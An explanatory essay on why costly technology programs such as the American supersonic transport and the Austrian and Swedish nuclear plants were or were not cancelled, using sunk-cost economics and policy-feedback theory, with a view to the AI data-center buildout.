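# Large technology programs cancelled after heavy spending, and whether the AI buildout could be

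## Why past spending usually protects a program

Large technology programs, such as a new airliner, a particle accelerator or a national fleet of nuclear reactors, incur much of their cost before they produce anything. Governments and companies usually finish the ones they start, even after the price has risen and the original reasons have weakened. But the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971 and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator already under construction in Texas, in 1993. Germany closed nuclear plants that still worked, the last of them in 2023. These cases are relevant to the AI buildout, which is the construction of data centers, and the purchase of chips and power supply for them, to train and run AI systems. Companies have put very large sums into the buildout, and whether those sums make it safe from reversal depends on how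 past spending protects a program.

Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost. The sum is the same whether a program continues or stops, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but people let it. In November 1981, as Congress prepared to review funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South, Senator Denton argued that stopping after an investment of $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) used the remark as an example of irrational reasoning, though it granted that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives. That leaves the question of why such a weak argument succeeds so often, and why it sometimes fails.

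### A rule that leaves out the past

A purely forward-looking owner would continue a program if

B − C > S − T

where B is the benefit expected from the finished program and C is the cost to complete, which covers only what the owner must still spend. S is the salvage value: what the land, equipment and materials would fetch. T is the termination cost, the price of stopping itself, such as contract settlements, compensation and dismantling. Money already spent appears on neither side. Barry Staw, a pioneer of research on persistence in failing projects, had several of the same items in view. *Project selection and termination*, published by the Project Management Institute, lists salvage value, closing costs and the size of the eventual payoff among the factors Staw proposed, along with whether the losses are temporary or permanent.

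Suppose a government plans to spend $10 billion on a new type of reactor and expects $12 billion in benefits. Then a cheaper rival technology appears, and the expected benefits drop to $7 billion. Under the rule, whether the government should continue depends on when this happens.

| $ billion | 20% complete | 80% complete |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent (ignored) | 2 | 8 |
| Expected benefits, B | 7 | 7 |
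| Cost to complete, C | 8 | 2 |
| **Continue: B − C** | **−1** | **5** |
| Salvage value, S | 0.5 | 1 |
| Termination cost, T | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| **Stop: S − T** | **0.2** | **−0.5** |
| Better choice | Stop, by 1.2 | Continue, by 5.5 |

The reactor costs $10 billion and yields $7 billion of benefits, so it was not worth starting. At 80 percent, the government should finish it anyway. Stopping is justified at 20 percent if expected benefits are below $8.2 billion, but at 80 percent only if they are below $1.5 billion. The program has become much harder to stop, even though nobody has committed the sunk cost fallacy.

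This protection holds only while spending brings the program closer to completion. Suppose the government has spent its $8 billion and the engineers then report that the remaining work will cost another $9 billion, not $2 billion. Continuing is now worth −2 and stopping −0.5, so the government should stop. It has spent four fifths of the original budget but less than half of the revised cost. Since B and C are both forecasts, and often come from the people who run the program, an apparent dispute over wasted money may really be about whose estimate of the remaining cost to believe.

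The rule also bears on a remark that Arkes and Blumer took from a nuclear industry executive, who said the "trick for the industry" was to get more plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licenses, the executive said, the companies would have sunk "a million tons of steel and concrete" into the sites, and no sane person would then halt the work. This reasoning is only partly irrational, contrary to Arkes and Blumer, because steel and concrete already in the ground lower the cost to complete. A company that builds quickly can therefore change the choice that even a perfectly rational regulator would later make.

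### The pull of money already spent

Psychologists have nevertheless found that people tend to put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in, which the rule does not seem to justify. They call this escalation of commitment. In one of the best-known experiments, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when a competitor brought out a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the money. A second group read that the company had spent nothing yet and could put its last $1 million of research funds into such a plane, against the same competitor. Only 10 of 60 said they would invest.

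The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the fallacy cleanly, because the two groups were offered different deals. The first group could get a $10 million plane for about $1 million more, while the second would get whatever plane $1 million buys. Arkes and Blumer saw part of this problem and ran the second version again with a budget of $10 million. The answers were the same, 10 to 50, but these students had to pay the whole $10 million, so no group without a sunk cost was offered the first group's deal. In another sample, students estimated the nearly finished plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, against 34 percent for the plane not yet begun. Arkes and Blumer interpreted the difference as inflated optimism, but someone who sincerely believed in a 41 percent chance might sensibly pay the last tenth of the cost.

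Their theater experiment was smaller and better controlled. They sold the same season ticket to the first 60 buyers at Ohio University, randomly charging each the full $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets each on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly, so the effect of a single payment wore off after about six months. In a construction program the effect may not wear off, because the owner makes new payments every year.

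Arkes and Blumer suspected that people continue a project because stopping would mean admitting waste. If so, the person who made the original decision should find it hardest to stop. Staw had tested this in 1976 with 240 business students. Some allocated $10 million to one of two divisions of an imaginary company, while others learned that another officer had done so. Both groups then saw the results and allocated a further $20 million. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail put the most into the same division again. Ross and Staw later applied the idea to a real program, the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island.

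Replications have only partly supported Staw's result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated his procedure with 400 people recruited online. Responsibility again raised commitment, but failure lowered it. Participants who had chosen the division themselves gave it $11.49 million after good results and $8.41 million after bad ones; those who had inherited the choice gave $9.02 million and $6.99 million. Unlike in Staw's study, the combination of responsibility and failure had no extra effect. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists two other attempts, one mixed and one failed. If the newer results are more accurate, people do cut back when a project goes badly, and the person who ends it is more likely to be someone who did not start it, such as one of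 the new officials that elections regularly bring in.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles statistically pooled earlier studies of escalation. *The psychology of project termination* cites it for the point that three causes have been studied far more than the others: sunk cost, self-justification and the urge to complete a project that is nearly done. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) cites the same work in describing sunk cost as one of several drivers of escalation. It adds that researchers have often confused sunk cost with the completion effect. The two are easy to confuse because a project that has already had a lot of money spent on it is usually also close to its end. Sleesman has offered California's high-speed rail line as an example of escalation, according to Delaware Public Media's *Why don't people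 give up when they're failing?* (2018). From the outside, however, it is hard to tell such a project from one whose remaining cost still looks worth paying, or from one with influential supporters.

Roth and colleagues pooled 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that it exists. Economic training did not reliably reduce it. The effect was weaker in older adults than in younger ones, and it was particularly strong among students, who are the usual subjects. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect on ministers and chief executives, who are older and generally not students.

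Some experiments have found no sunk-cost effect. In a large field experiment in Zambia, cited by Roth and colleagues, households that paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found no standard sunk-cost bias when participants chose whether to continue or abandon a two-stage investment, which is closer to a construction program than a theater ticket is. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) calls the effect "empirically elusive" and argues that random discounts, the method used in the theater experiment, may be a poor way to produce it. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most experiments on escalation have relied on hypothetical scenarios, and almost none have tested personal responsibility with real consequences. The tendency is probably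 real, but it looks too variable to explain by itself why governments finish bad programs.

### The constituencies that spending creates

Senator Denton represented Alabama, one of the states the waterway runs through, which suggests a simpler reason for the speech. Spending on a program gives people reasons to want it to continue: contractors win orders, workers settle near the site, districts collect wages and taxes, and officials build agencies and careers around it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics through the groups, interests and expectations it creates. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, trace the idea to E. E. Schattschneider's observation that "a new policy creates a new politics".

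Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War are a clear example of how past spending protects a program. As the benefits grew, the Bureau of Pensions became one of the largest agencies of the federal government. The main veterans' organization, the Grand Army of the Republic, gained members and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. Each expansion enlarged the group that had a reason to ask for the next one.

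A program is entrenched when it has become politically hard to stop in this way. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly. A senator may know that a canal is a poor bargain for the country and still vote for it, because the whole country pays for work that goes to the senator's state. The money already spent then gives the senator a respectable argument for spending more.

Political protection need not grow in step with economic protection. As work advances, the remaining cost falls, which strengthens the owner's case for finishing but reduces the contractors' future income. A program near completion may also still lack the permanent staff, customers and local tax base of an operating plant. Jacobs and Mettler, who studied the American health reform of 2010, argue that feedback effects do not always appear and that other forces can offset them, so having beneficiaries does not guarantee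 an effective defense.

A program's costs can also weaken it by creating opponents or driving away supporters, which is called self-undermining feedback. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, Jacobs and Weaver (2010) objected that scholars had put too much emphasis on feedback that strengthens policies, when negative feedback is likely to be very common. The Civil War pensions' link with party patronage, for example, eventually eroded support for them and for a broader system of old-age pensions.

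The theory has three mechanisms for democracies. In the first, groups that are already organized suffer unexpected losses. For example, an overrun on one project may take money from another project's budget and turn that project's supporters into opponents. The second works through elections, because voters tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to draw attention to what a program costs. In the third, a long construction schedule leaves time for cheaper substitutes to appear. These lower B in the continuation rule, since a program's benefit is only what it adds to the next best option.

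Self-undermining feedback is a reason to expect reversals because the program itself creates the opposition. The spending that brings it closer to completion also adds to somebody's tax or electricity bill. In *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, Daugbjerg and Bazzan used the idea to explain how feedback can lead to the termination of an instrument of environmental regulation. That is useful evidence that the mechanism operates, but ending a regulation is a weaker test than abandoning a half-built plant that has already cost billions of dollars. Jacobs and Weaver themselves stress that the effects of feedback depend on other features of the setting.

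One such feature is the number and position of veto points. A veto point is a stage at which one body, such as a legislature, regulator, court or local council, can stop a program. An early use of the term was to explain why Swiss physicians could fight off health reforms more successfully than French or Swedish physicians, because federalism and referendums gave them more places to do it. Whether veto points protect a program under construction depends largely on which side needs the approval. If the program's funding requires a new vote every year, opponents have to win only once. But when a program already has its permits and funds, and stopping it takes a new law, opponents must get that law through every stage.

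A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that moves an issue up the political agenda. It can bring in people who had paid no attention before and move the decision away from the specialists who normally make it. But the program's beneficiaries often use their resources to restore the old position once attention fades.

A phase-out is the outcome hardest to reconcile with the continuation rule, because it ends the use of a technology over a set period and closes even plants that already work. A working plant has no cost to complete, so it is worth keeping if its future benefits, after running costs, exceed its salvage value minus the cost of closing it. That threshold can be below zero where closure is expensive. If only future costs and benefits count, a phase-out makes sense only when decision-makers think the remaining benefits are very low, perhaps because they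 subtract a large amount for the risk of an accident.

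## The American supersonic transport, 1963–1971

The supersonic transport, or SST, was an airliner meant to fly faster than sound. When Congress cut off its funding in March 1971, the federal government had spent about $860 million and Boeing had not finished the first of two prototypes. Three presidents had backed the plane. The Senate supported it by more than two to one in December 1969, but a year later the same Senate voted to end it.

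### An answer to Concorde

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. According to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* (2025), Britain had first tried to persuade the United States to share the work, but American officials wanted a faster plane of their own. Pan American World Airways then took options on six Concordes. A committee under Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended an American competitor, and days later, in June 1963, President Kennedy announced one at the Air Force Academy.

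The aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force all wanted the plane. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the program, describes a general conviction among them that supersonic travel was the inevitable next step, and a fear that foreign control of the market would hurt American prestige and exports. It compares the decision to the arms race, because officials seemed to realize that the technology was premature but felt they had to match a rival. Defenders of AI spending now argue that the United States has to match China. The economic case for the plane was weak from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had found "no economic justification for an SST program".

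Kennedy's proposal set decision points at which the government could redirect or end the program. It named three dangers: that engineers would fail to solve the technical problems, that the plane would be unprofitable, and that its sonic boom would disturb the public too much.

A sonic boom is the shock wave of a plane flying faster than sound. It sounds like an explosion to people on the ground, in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal limited the boom to 2 psf while the plane accelerated and 1.5 psf while it cruised. According to the proposal, the public would accept 1 psf, there would be scattered public reaction at 1.5, and 2.5 would be comparable to thunder at close range. The plane was to weigh 350,000 pounds, use existing airports and cost about as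 much to operate as ordinary jets.

### Three grounds for stopping, and a decision to continue

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the program, tested sonic booms on Oklahoma City. For five months it exposed the city's 300,000 people to eight booms a day, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. More than 15,000 people complained, almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, and the government paid out $218,000. If the poll was representative, about 80,000 residents did not expect to get used to the booms, which were weaker than Kennedy's limits allowed in cruising flight. A route across the country would pass over many cities, but the FAA continued to base many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

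The technical trouble came from the wings. A wing that suits supersonic flight works badly at low speed, so the plane needs longer runways and more powerful, noisier engines. Lockheed proposed a fixed triangular wing, like Concorde's. Boeing proposed wings that changed shape in flight, and the government chose Boeing on the last day of 1966. Twenty-two months later, Boeing abandoned that design because the machinery that held and moved the wings weighed too much. The FAA then had to choose between a less economical plane of the original size, a larger one with a stronger sonic boom, and cancellation.

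The government chose the larger plane. The design grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's figure, and the expected sonic boom rose to 2 psf in cruising flight and 3.5 psf during acceleration. The government also chose a much louder engine from General Electric over a relatively quiet one from Pratt and Whitney. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an unnamed official had told the *New York Times* in 1966.

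These choices did not fix the program's economics. After taking office in January 1969, President Nixon ordered two reviews. A committee of senior officials conducted the first. Its economics panel found "a large element of doubt" that the plane could compete with subsonic jets, and its environment panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. Another panel concluded that foreign competition, the original reason for the program, was not materializing, because Concorde was likely to be too noisy and too expensive to run. Outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin conducted the second review. The Garwin report recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support for the prototypes.

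All three of Kennedy's dangers had now happened. On September 23, 1969, half a year after receiving the reviews, Nixon announced that the program would continue. The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin forced the release of the committee's papers that autumn, but the Garwin report stayed secret until after the program ended.

Nixon gave the same reason as Kennedy for supporting the program, that the United States should keep leading the world in air transport. Personal responsibility, which Staw had found to increase commitment, does not explain his support well, because he had inherited the program and could have blamed its failure on two Democratic predecessors. The case history attributes it more to an informal alliance of the FAA, Boeing and the senators from Washington State, where Boeing was based. It argues that by 1969 almost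 nobody directly responsible for reviewing the program would seriously consider cancelling it.

The reversal by the president's science advisor, Lee DuBridge, shows how little freedom officials had to disagree with the president. In March 1969 DuBridge wrote that the government should not subsidize a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin asked the members of the review committee whether they had changed their minds, and only DuBridge had. DuBridge, who told a congressman "I am a soldier", now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the problems.

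### How support in Congress collapsed

Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, the senators from Washington State, chaired committees and subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars for other programs. This gave them much more power to reward or punish colleagues than Proxmire, who led the opposition. After one vote in 1967, Magnuson boasted that Proxmire had won only nineteen senators and that he could have had half of those if he needed them. In December 1969 Proxmire tried again and lost by 58 to 22, even though the committee's unfavorable papers were public by then.

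An aide to Magnuson later said the method stopped working because senators will trade a vote on a matter that few people are watching, but not on a glaring national issue. The opponents began with very little, but they made the airliner into such an issue.

William Shurcliff, who helped administer an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the Harvard biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings and on weekends. He sent press releases to about 200 newspapers, and newspapers widely reprinted the maps he drew of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create. The league grew to about 4,000 members. Its handbook on the plane sold more than 100,000 copies, and Shurcliff bought another 10,000 at sixteen cents each to mail to members of Congress, airline officials and others. Small sums paid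 for most of the American campaign. When the league ran short, a one-line appeal at the bottom of its newsletter usually brought in about $10,000.

In 1970 Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had become disenchanted with the plane while working at the Department of Transportation, brought the groups together in a Coalition Against the SST. The coalition and two Senate aides persuaded fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the program. The economists ranged from Milton Friedman, an advocate of free markets, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who favored a large role for government. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss the opposition as hostility to industry or progress.

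The coalition also challenged the program's most dependable source of votes, its contracts. Programs like this normally survive because a contract is more visible than a slightly higher tax bill. The Department of Transportation had sent each congressional office a map showing how much its state could expect to earn from subcontracts. George Eads, a Princeton economist, prepared another map comparing those earnings with what each state would pay in taxes for the plane. All but a few states came out behind. In the House debate of March 1971, Representative Edwards of California said three states would come out ahead.

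Garwin could not release the secret report, but he could testify as an individual. His most quoted point was that the SST would make as much noise at takeoff as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The SST was rated at 125 decibels, and the limit for new subsonic jets was 108. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so the 17-decibel gap is a factor of 10^1.7, or about fifty. By March 1971 the program's supporters said a modified engine would meet the limit, but it existed only as a design, and the prototypes would not have used it.

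Russell Train, who then chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, also broke with the administration. He told Proxmire's committee in May 1970 that 500 supersonic airliners might eventually raise the water content of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 percent, which could warm the surface and destroy part of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. An aide to Proxmire said the testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness" to fears that people had dismissed as scare stories. Later research suggested that water vapor mattered less than it had seemed to, and the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust mattered more.

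That month the House approved the program's funding by only 176 to 172. Environmentalists in many states then made the plane an issue in the 1970 congressional elections, and senators who had always voted for it promised to oppose it. Some may have made the promise lightly because Proxmire had always lost by a wide margin, so they did not expect their votes to matter.

On December 3, 1970, the Senate voted 52 to 41 to remove the program's $289.9 million, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The members elected in November had not yet taken office, so the reversal came from sitting senators, who changed their votes after opponents had made support for the program hard to defend in their home states.

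### The votes

The House still wanted to fund the plane. Negotiators from the two chambers restored the money, and the House agreed, but on December 29 the Senate killed the resulting bill, which carried the budget of the whole Department of Transportation. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act*, a stopgap law of January 2, 1971, funded the department, including the SST, only until March 30. This kept the program alive but gave its opponents a deadline. The next funding resolution put the plane in its own section, so the House could vote separately to remove it without affecting roads, airports or transit.

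| Date | Chamber and question | For the SST | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 17, 1969 | Senate: strike the funds | 58 | 22 | Voteview |
| May 1970 | House: approve the funds | 176 | 172 | *The Supersonic Transport* |
| Dec. 3, 1970 | Senate: strike the funds | 41 | 52 | Voteview |
| Dec. 8, 1970 | House: set aside a motion to accept the Senate's cut | 213 | 174 | Voteview |
| Mar. 18, 1971 | House: strike the funds, first vote | 204 | 217 | Voteview |
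| Mar. 18, 1971 | House: strike the funds, second vote | 203 | 216 | Congressional Record |
| Mar. 24, 1971 | Senate: restore the funds | 46 | 51 | Voteview |
| May 12, 1971 | House: continue the program | 201 | 195 | Voteview |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate: strike the funds | 37 | 58 | Voteview |

Accounts of March 18 disagree on the count because the House voted twice on the same amendment, offered by Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois, but the plane lost in every account. The first vote was in the Committee of the Whole, a form in which the full House meets to debate and amend bills, and the second was a formal roll call. The Congressional Record (1971) gives the counts as 217–204 and then 216–203. Voteview and a Reuters report in Papers Past, *U.S. supersonic project set-back*, give the roll call as 215–204. Representative Scheuer of New York switched his vote from nay to yea, which would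 account for the difference. Reuters and The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* give the first vote as 218–204, which was probably an early count.

The SST lost narrowly, and defections played a smaller part than the result suggests. Between December and the first vote in March, supporters in the House lost only nine votes, while opponents gained 43. Part of that gain came from higher attendance, as 34 more members voted. The November elections had also brought in 56 new representatives. The comparison is rough because the December vote was on a procedural motion.

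### Finishing, stopping and starting again

Both sides in the March debate argued about money already spent. Representative Pelly of Washington State gave the administration's figures in the Congressional Record (1971) for March 17. By the end of the month the government would have spent $864 million. Finishing the prototypes would cost $478 million more, and cancelling would cost $178 million in contract settlements. Pelly argued that an extra $300 million would buy the country two aircraft, while cancellation would leave it with nothing.

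This reasoning was better than Senator Denton's defense of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, because it compared future costs. If nothing could be salvaged, the continuation rule favored finishing as long as the prototypes were worth more than $300 million. That threshold rose to $381 million if termination cost $97 million, as opponents estimated. Other speakers were less careful. Representative Mizell of North Carolina said the prototypes would cost only $112 million more than cancelling, a figure that seems to come from subtracting the termination cost from a single year's budget of $290 million. Representative Daniels of New Jersey believed that cancelling would cost the government as much as finishing.

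The prototypes could not carry paying passengers. Yates put the further cost of a commercial version at $3 billion to $4 billion and doubted that Boeing could raise the money privately. Boeing would have to sell 300 planes before royalties repaid the government's investment, and airlines had reserved only 122. Yates also predicted what supporters would say once the prototypes existed: "We have about $1.5 billion in the prototypes. How can we stop now?" This prediction weakened Pelly's argument, because members who expected the next request to be just as hard to refuse had to count its cost too.

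Representative Broyhill of Virginia, who had previously supported the program, also used past spending as an argument for stopping. He said the $800 million already committed was a sufficient public contribution and that private capital should provide the rest. Others pointed to competing claims on the budget. The administration had cut the year's commitments to urban mass transit from $600 million to $400 million, and Representative Koch of New York complained that two prototypes were getting more money than the whole country's transit systems. This is the first of Jacobs and Weaver's mechanisms, in which a program creates opponents by taking money from other groups.

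Concern about jobs won the plane some support in Congress. About 13,000 people worked on it, in an industry already in recession. Representative Cotter of Connecticut thought sales of 300 planes unrealistic and doubted that anyone could solve the sonic boom, but he voted to continue because cancellation would put 1,200 to 1,500 people in the Hartford area out of work. Representative Hogan of Maryland, who had previously withheld support, was persuaded partly by the state of the economy and partly by the argument that finishing would cost only $300 million more than stopping.

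After the Senate confirmed the decision on March 24, Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers, broke up its design team and closed the Seattle factory where it had been building the prototype, according to TIME's *Half a Wing for the SST*. On May 12, the administration and House Republican leaders persuaded the House to revive the program by a vote of 201 to 195. The vote was on $85.3 million, less than a fifth of the $478 million that completion had required in March. Even $478 million was now too little, because that estimate assumed an intact workforce and an open factory. The case for the prototypes was therefore weaker in May than when Congress had rejected them.

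A week later the Senate refused again, by 58 to 37, a wider margin than in March. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported that it then voted 92 to 3 to pay termination costs to the manufacturers and to the airlines that had invested in the plane. The Senate had agreed to $155.8 million, but the House cut this to $97.3 million, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Move* (1971). On July 29 the House accepted a Senate amendment on termination funds by 307 to 99, according to Voteview. Compensation was much less divisive than the airplane, perhaps because a settlement gave the companies that had lost the main fight a definite payment.

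### Concorde and the claim that the SST was not far enough along

American Heritage suggests that the arguments for the plane might have prevailed if the project had been further along, with more money and jobs at stake. Concorde seems to support this. It was several years ahead of the American plane, and Britain and France finished it despite its own rising costs and damaging sonic boom.

Concorde survived because its founding treaty made it expensive for Britain to leave. The 1962 agreement with France contained no clause allowing either country to withdraw. Harold Wilson's Labour government wanted to leave when it took office in October 1964, but it faced the prospect of a French claim for damages at the International Court of Justice, and it stayed in. Concorde, which did not fly until 1969, was less advanced at that point than the American program was in 1971, so its progress does not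 explain why Britain stayed. The American government's obligations were to its own contractors, and Congress could settle those for less than $200 million.

Past spending may have mattered more to Concorde later on. Pan American and TWA dropped their options in 1973, when prototypes had been flying for four years, but the British and French governments still went ahead. Only British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned, bought the plane. Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts* puts the combined British and French development cost at $3.5 billion or more, for twenty aircraft, of which fourteen entered airline service. It also offers an explanation other than sunk cost, that Concorde brought prestige and served as a trial of European cooperation that later helped Airbus, while the United States already had a strong aircraft industry and the Apollo moon program. If so, the governments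 were paying for benefits that ticket sales did not measure, and Concorde's survival is weaker evidence that past spending kept the program going.

By March 1971 the government had spent about 64 percent of the planned federal cost of the American prototypes. The share falls to between 16 and 20 percent if Yates's $3 billion to $4 billion for a commercial version is included. If the swing-wing failure had not delayed the program by several years, prototypes might already have been flying when Congress took up the dispute. But the largest expense would still have been ahead, so Congress would have been deciding on billions of dollars instead of hundreds of millions. By then the Boeing 747 was also flying profitably, carrying far more passengers and using far less fuel per seat than the supersonic plane would have. More jobs would have depended on the decision, and this part of American Heritage's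 claim is the hardest to rule out.

The two countries also differed in who could stop a program. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons controls its own budget, so a small group of ministers could keep Concorde going. Nixon likewise continued the SST against the advice of both reviews, but its funding needed regular approval from two separately elected chambers. In March 1971, with the stopgap funding about to expire, both chambers refused, which ended the program.

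## The first nuclear phase-outs: Austria, Sweden and Italy, 1978–1990

The American airliner lost its funding before either prototype had flown, so its supporters could argue that a more advanced program would have survived. Austria is a test of that claim because its voters rejected a finished nuclear power plant in November 1978, and the plant never produced any electricity. Sweden officially chose a phase-out after a referendum in 1980, but then doubled the number of its reactors. Italians voted only on sites, subsidies and foreign projects in 1987, but their government went on to close every nuclear plant in the country.

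### Austria's finished plant

The plant stands at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometers west of Vienna. A conservative government approved it in 1969, according to *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria* by hdgö, the country's museum of contemporary history. Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government made the final decision to build in 1971. According to Christian Forstner in Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (2020), Verbund, the federal electricity company, held half of the project, and seven companies controlled by the state governments held the rest. The owners planned three plants, beginning with this reactor of about 700 megawatts.

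By 1978 Zwentendorf had all its permits and was ready to start. *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, gives "We can't waste all that money!" as the other side's strongest argument. A better argument was that completing the plant would cost almost nothing, so it was worth starting unless the running costs, the waste and the risk of an accident outweighed the value of its electricity. Forstner puts the money already spent at 14 billion schillings, while a 1987 newspaper column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows gives 8 billion, or about a billion dollars. The higher figure may include the cost of maintaining the idle plant.

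Kreisky had not originally planned a referendum. In 1976 his government began a series of public debates between experts, which its opponents soon dominated. About 1,000 people came to the Vienna debate in January 1977. Nine in ten of them opposed nuclear power, and they elected their own chairman. The government then referred the decision to parliament, expecting support from the opposition People's Party, whose most influential groups wanted nuclear power. But the party said it supported nuclear power and opposed starting this plant, on safety grounds. That would have left the Social Democrats alone responsible for Zwentendorf, and in June 1978 Kreisky announced a referendum. He expected to win it, according to *Before the referendum*, a history on the Zwentendorf plant's website. The trade unions, industry and the chamber of commerce were on his side.

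Kreisky also promised to resign if he lost, which gave People's Party supporters a reason to vote no even if they wanted the plant. On November 5, 50.47 percent of voters rejected it. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* gives a count of 1,606,308 no votes, which implies a margin of about 30,000, so the plant would have started if about 15,000 of those voters had voted yes.

Forstner thinks that some conservatives probably did vote no to get rid of Kreisky. He also blames the Social Democrats for failing to mobilize their own supporters, since turnout was only 64 percent, compared with more than 91 percent in the parliamentary elections of 1971, 1975 and 1979. But the turnout figure doesn't show whose supporters stayed at home. Regional politics also mattered. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, 84 percent voted no. People there had protested for years against a planned Swiss plant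 just across the border, and even the state's Social Democrats opposed Zwentendorf. In Lower Austria, where the plant stands, a narrow majority wanted to start it. The margin was so small that any of these causes could have decided the result, so it is impossible to tell whether Zwentendorf would have lost on its merits.

Kreisky stayed in office. A month later parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission, without a dissenting vote. According to Forstner, repeal required a two-thirds majority and another referendum. The owners kept the plant in working order, with 200 employees, until 1985, when Chancellor Fred Sinowatz tried and failed to lift the ban. Zwentendorf then supplied spare parts for similar German reactors. In 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution. The Austrian chapter of Müller and Thurner's *Phasing-out and Phasing-in* is subtitled "From Party Competition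 Accident to State Doctrine".

The ban lasted partly because starting the plant now required two thirds of parliament and a second referendum, whereas stopping it had required only a majority vote. Few people had a strong interest in overturning the ban, since the plant had never supplied a customer and its staff was small. Accidents then made the decision look prudent. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, less than five months after the vote, and one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. But no accident had preceded the referendum, so even a finished plant can be stopped without a focusing event.

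### Sweden's three ways to phase out nuclear power

Sweden had much more to lose, with six reactors running by 1980 and six more finished or under construction. The manufacturer ASEA had developed its own design without an American license, and in the early 1970s the industry had hoped to build 24 reactors. Opposition then grew quickly. Thorbjörn Fälldin, leader of the Centre Party, became prime minister in 1976 after campaigning against nuclear power, but his coalition partners supported it, and the government broke up over the issue two years later.

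In March 1979 the People's Campaign against Atomic Power began collecting signatures for a referendum. The Social Democrats, Conservatives and Liberals refused to hold one, saying the subject was too complicated. The accident at Three Mile Island happened during the petition drive, and within a week the Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, had changed his mind. The other two parties soon followed. Arne Kaijser explains in his chapter on Sweden in Kirchhof that a referendum allowed the parties to keep the accident from becoming a major issue in that September's election.

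The campaigners had expected a choice between a phase-out and further expansion. But the Social Democrats did not want to back the same option as the Conservatives, so the ballot had three options.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Conservatives | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Communists, People's Campaign |
| Reactors | Run up to 12, build no more | Run up to 12, build no more | Close the 6 in use within ten years, start no others |
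| Further demands | None of note | Public ownership, no electric heating in homes | More renewable energy and conservation |
| Share of the vote, March 1980 | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

Lines 1 and 2 also provided for a phase-out of nuclear power in Sweden, at whatever pace employment and welfare allowed. Almost 97 percent of voters therefore chose an option that its supporters called a phase-out, including the 58 percent who voted to double the number of reactors. Less than two weeks later, the CIA memorandum *Sweden* (1980) interpreted the result as acceptance of expansion by a wide margin.

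Parliament added the 2010 deadline, which was not part of Lines 1 and 2, in June 1980. It assumed that a reactor would last about 25 years and that the last two would start in 1985. If that was right, no reactor would have to close before the end of its expected economic life. Such a phase-out costs the owners very little and is a much weaker commitment than closing plants with decades of use left.

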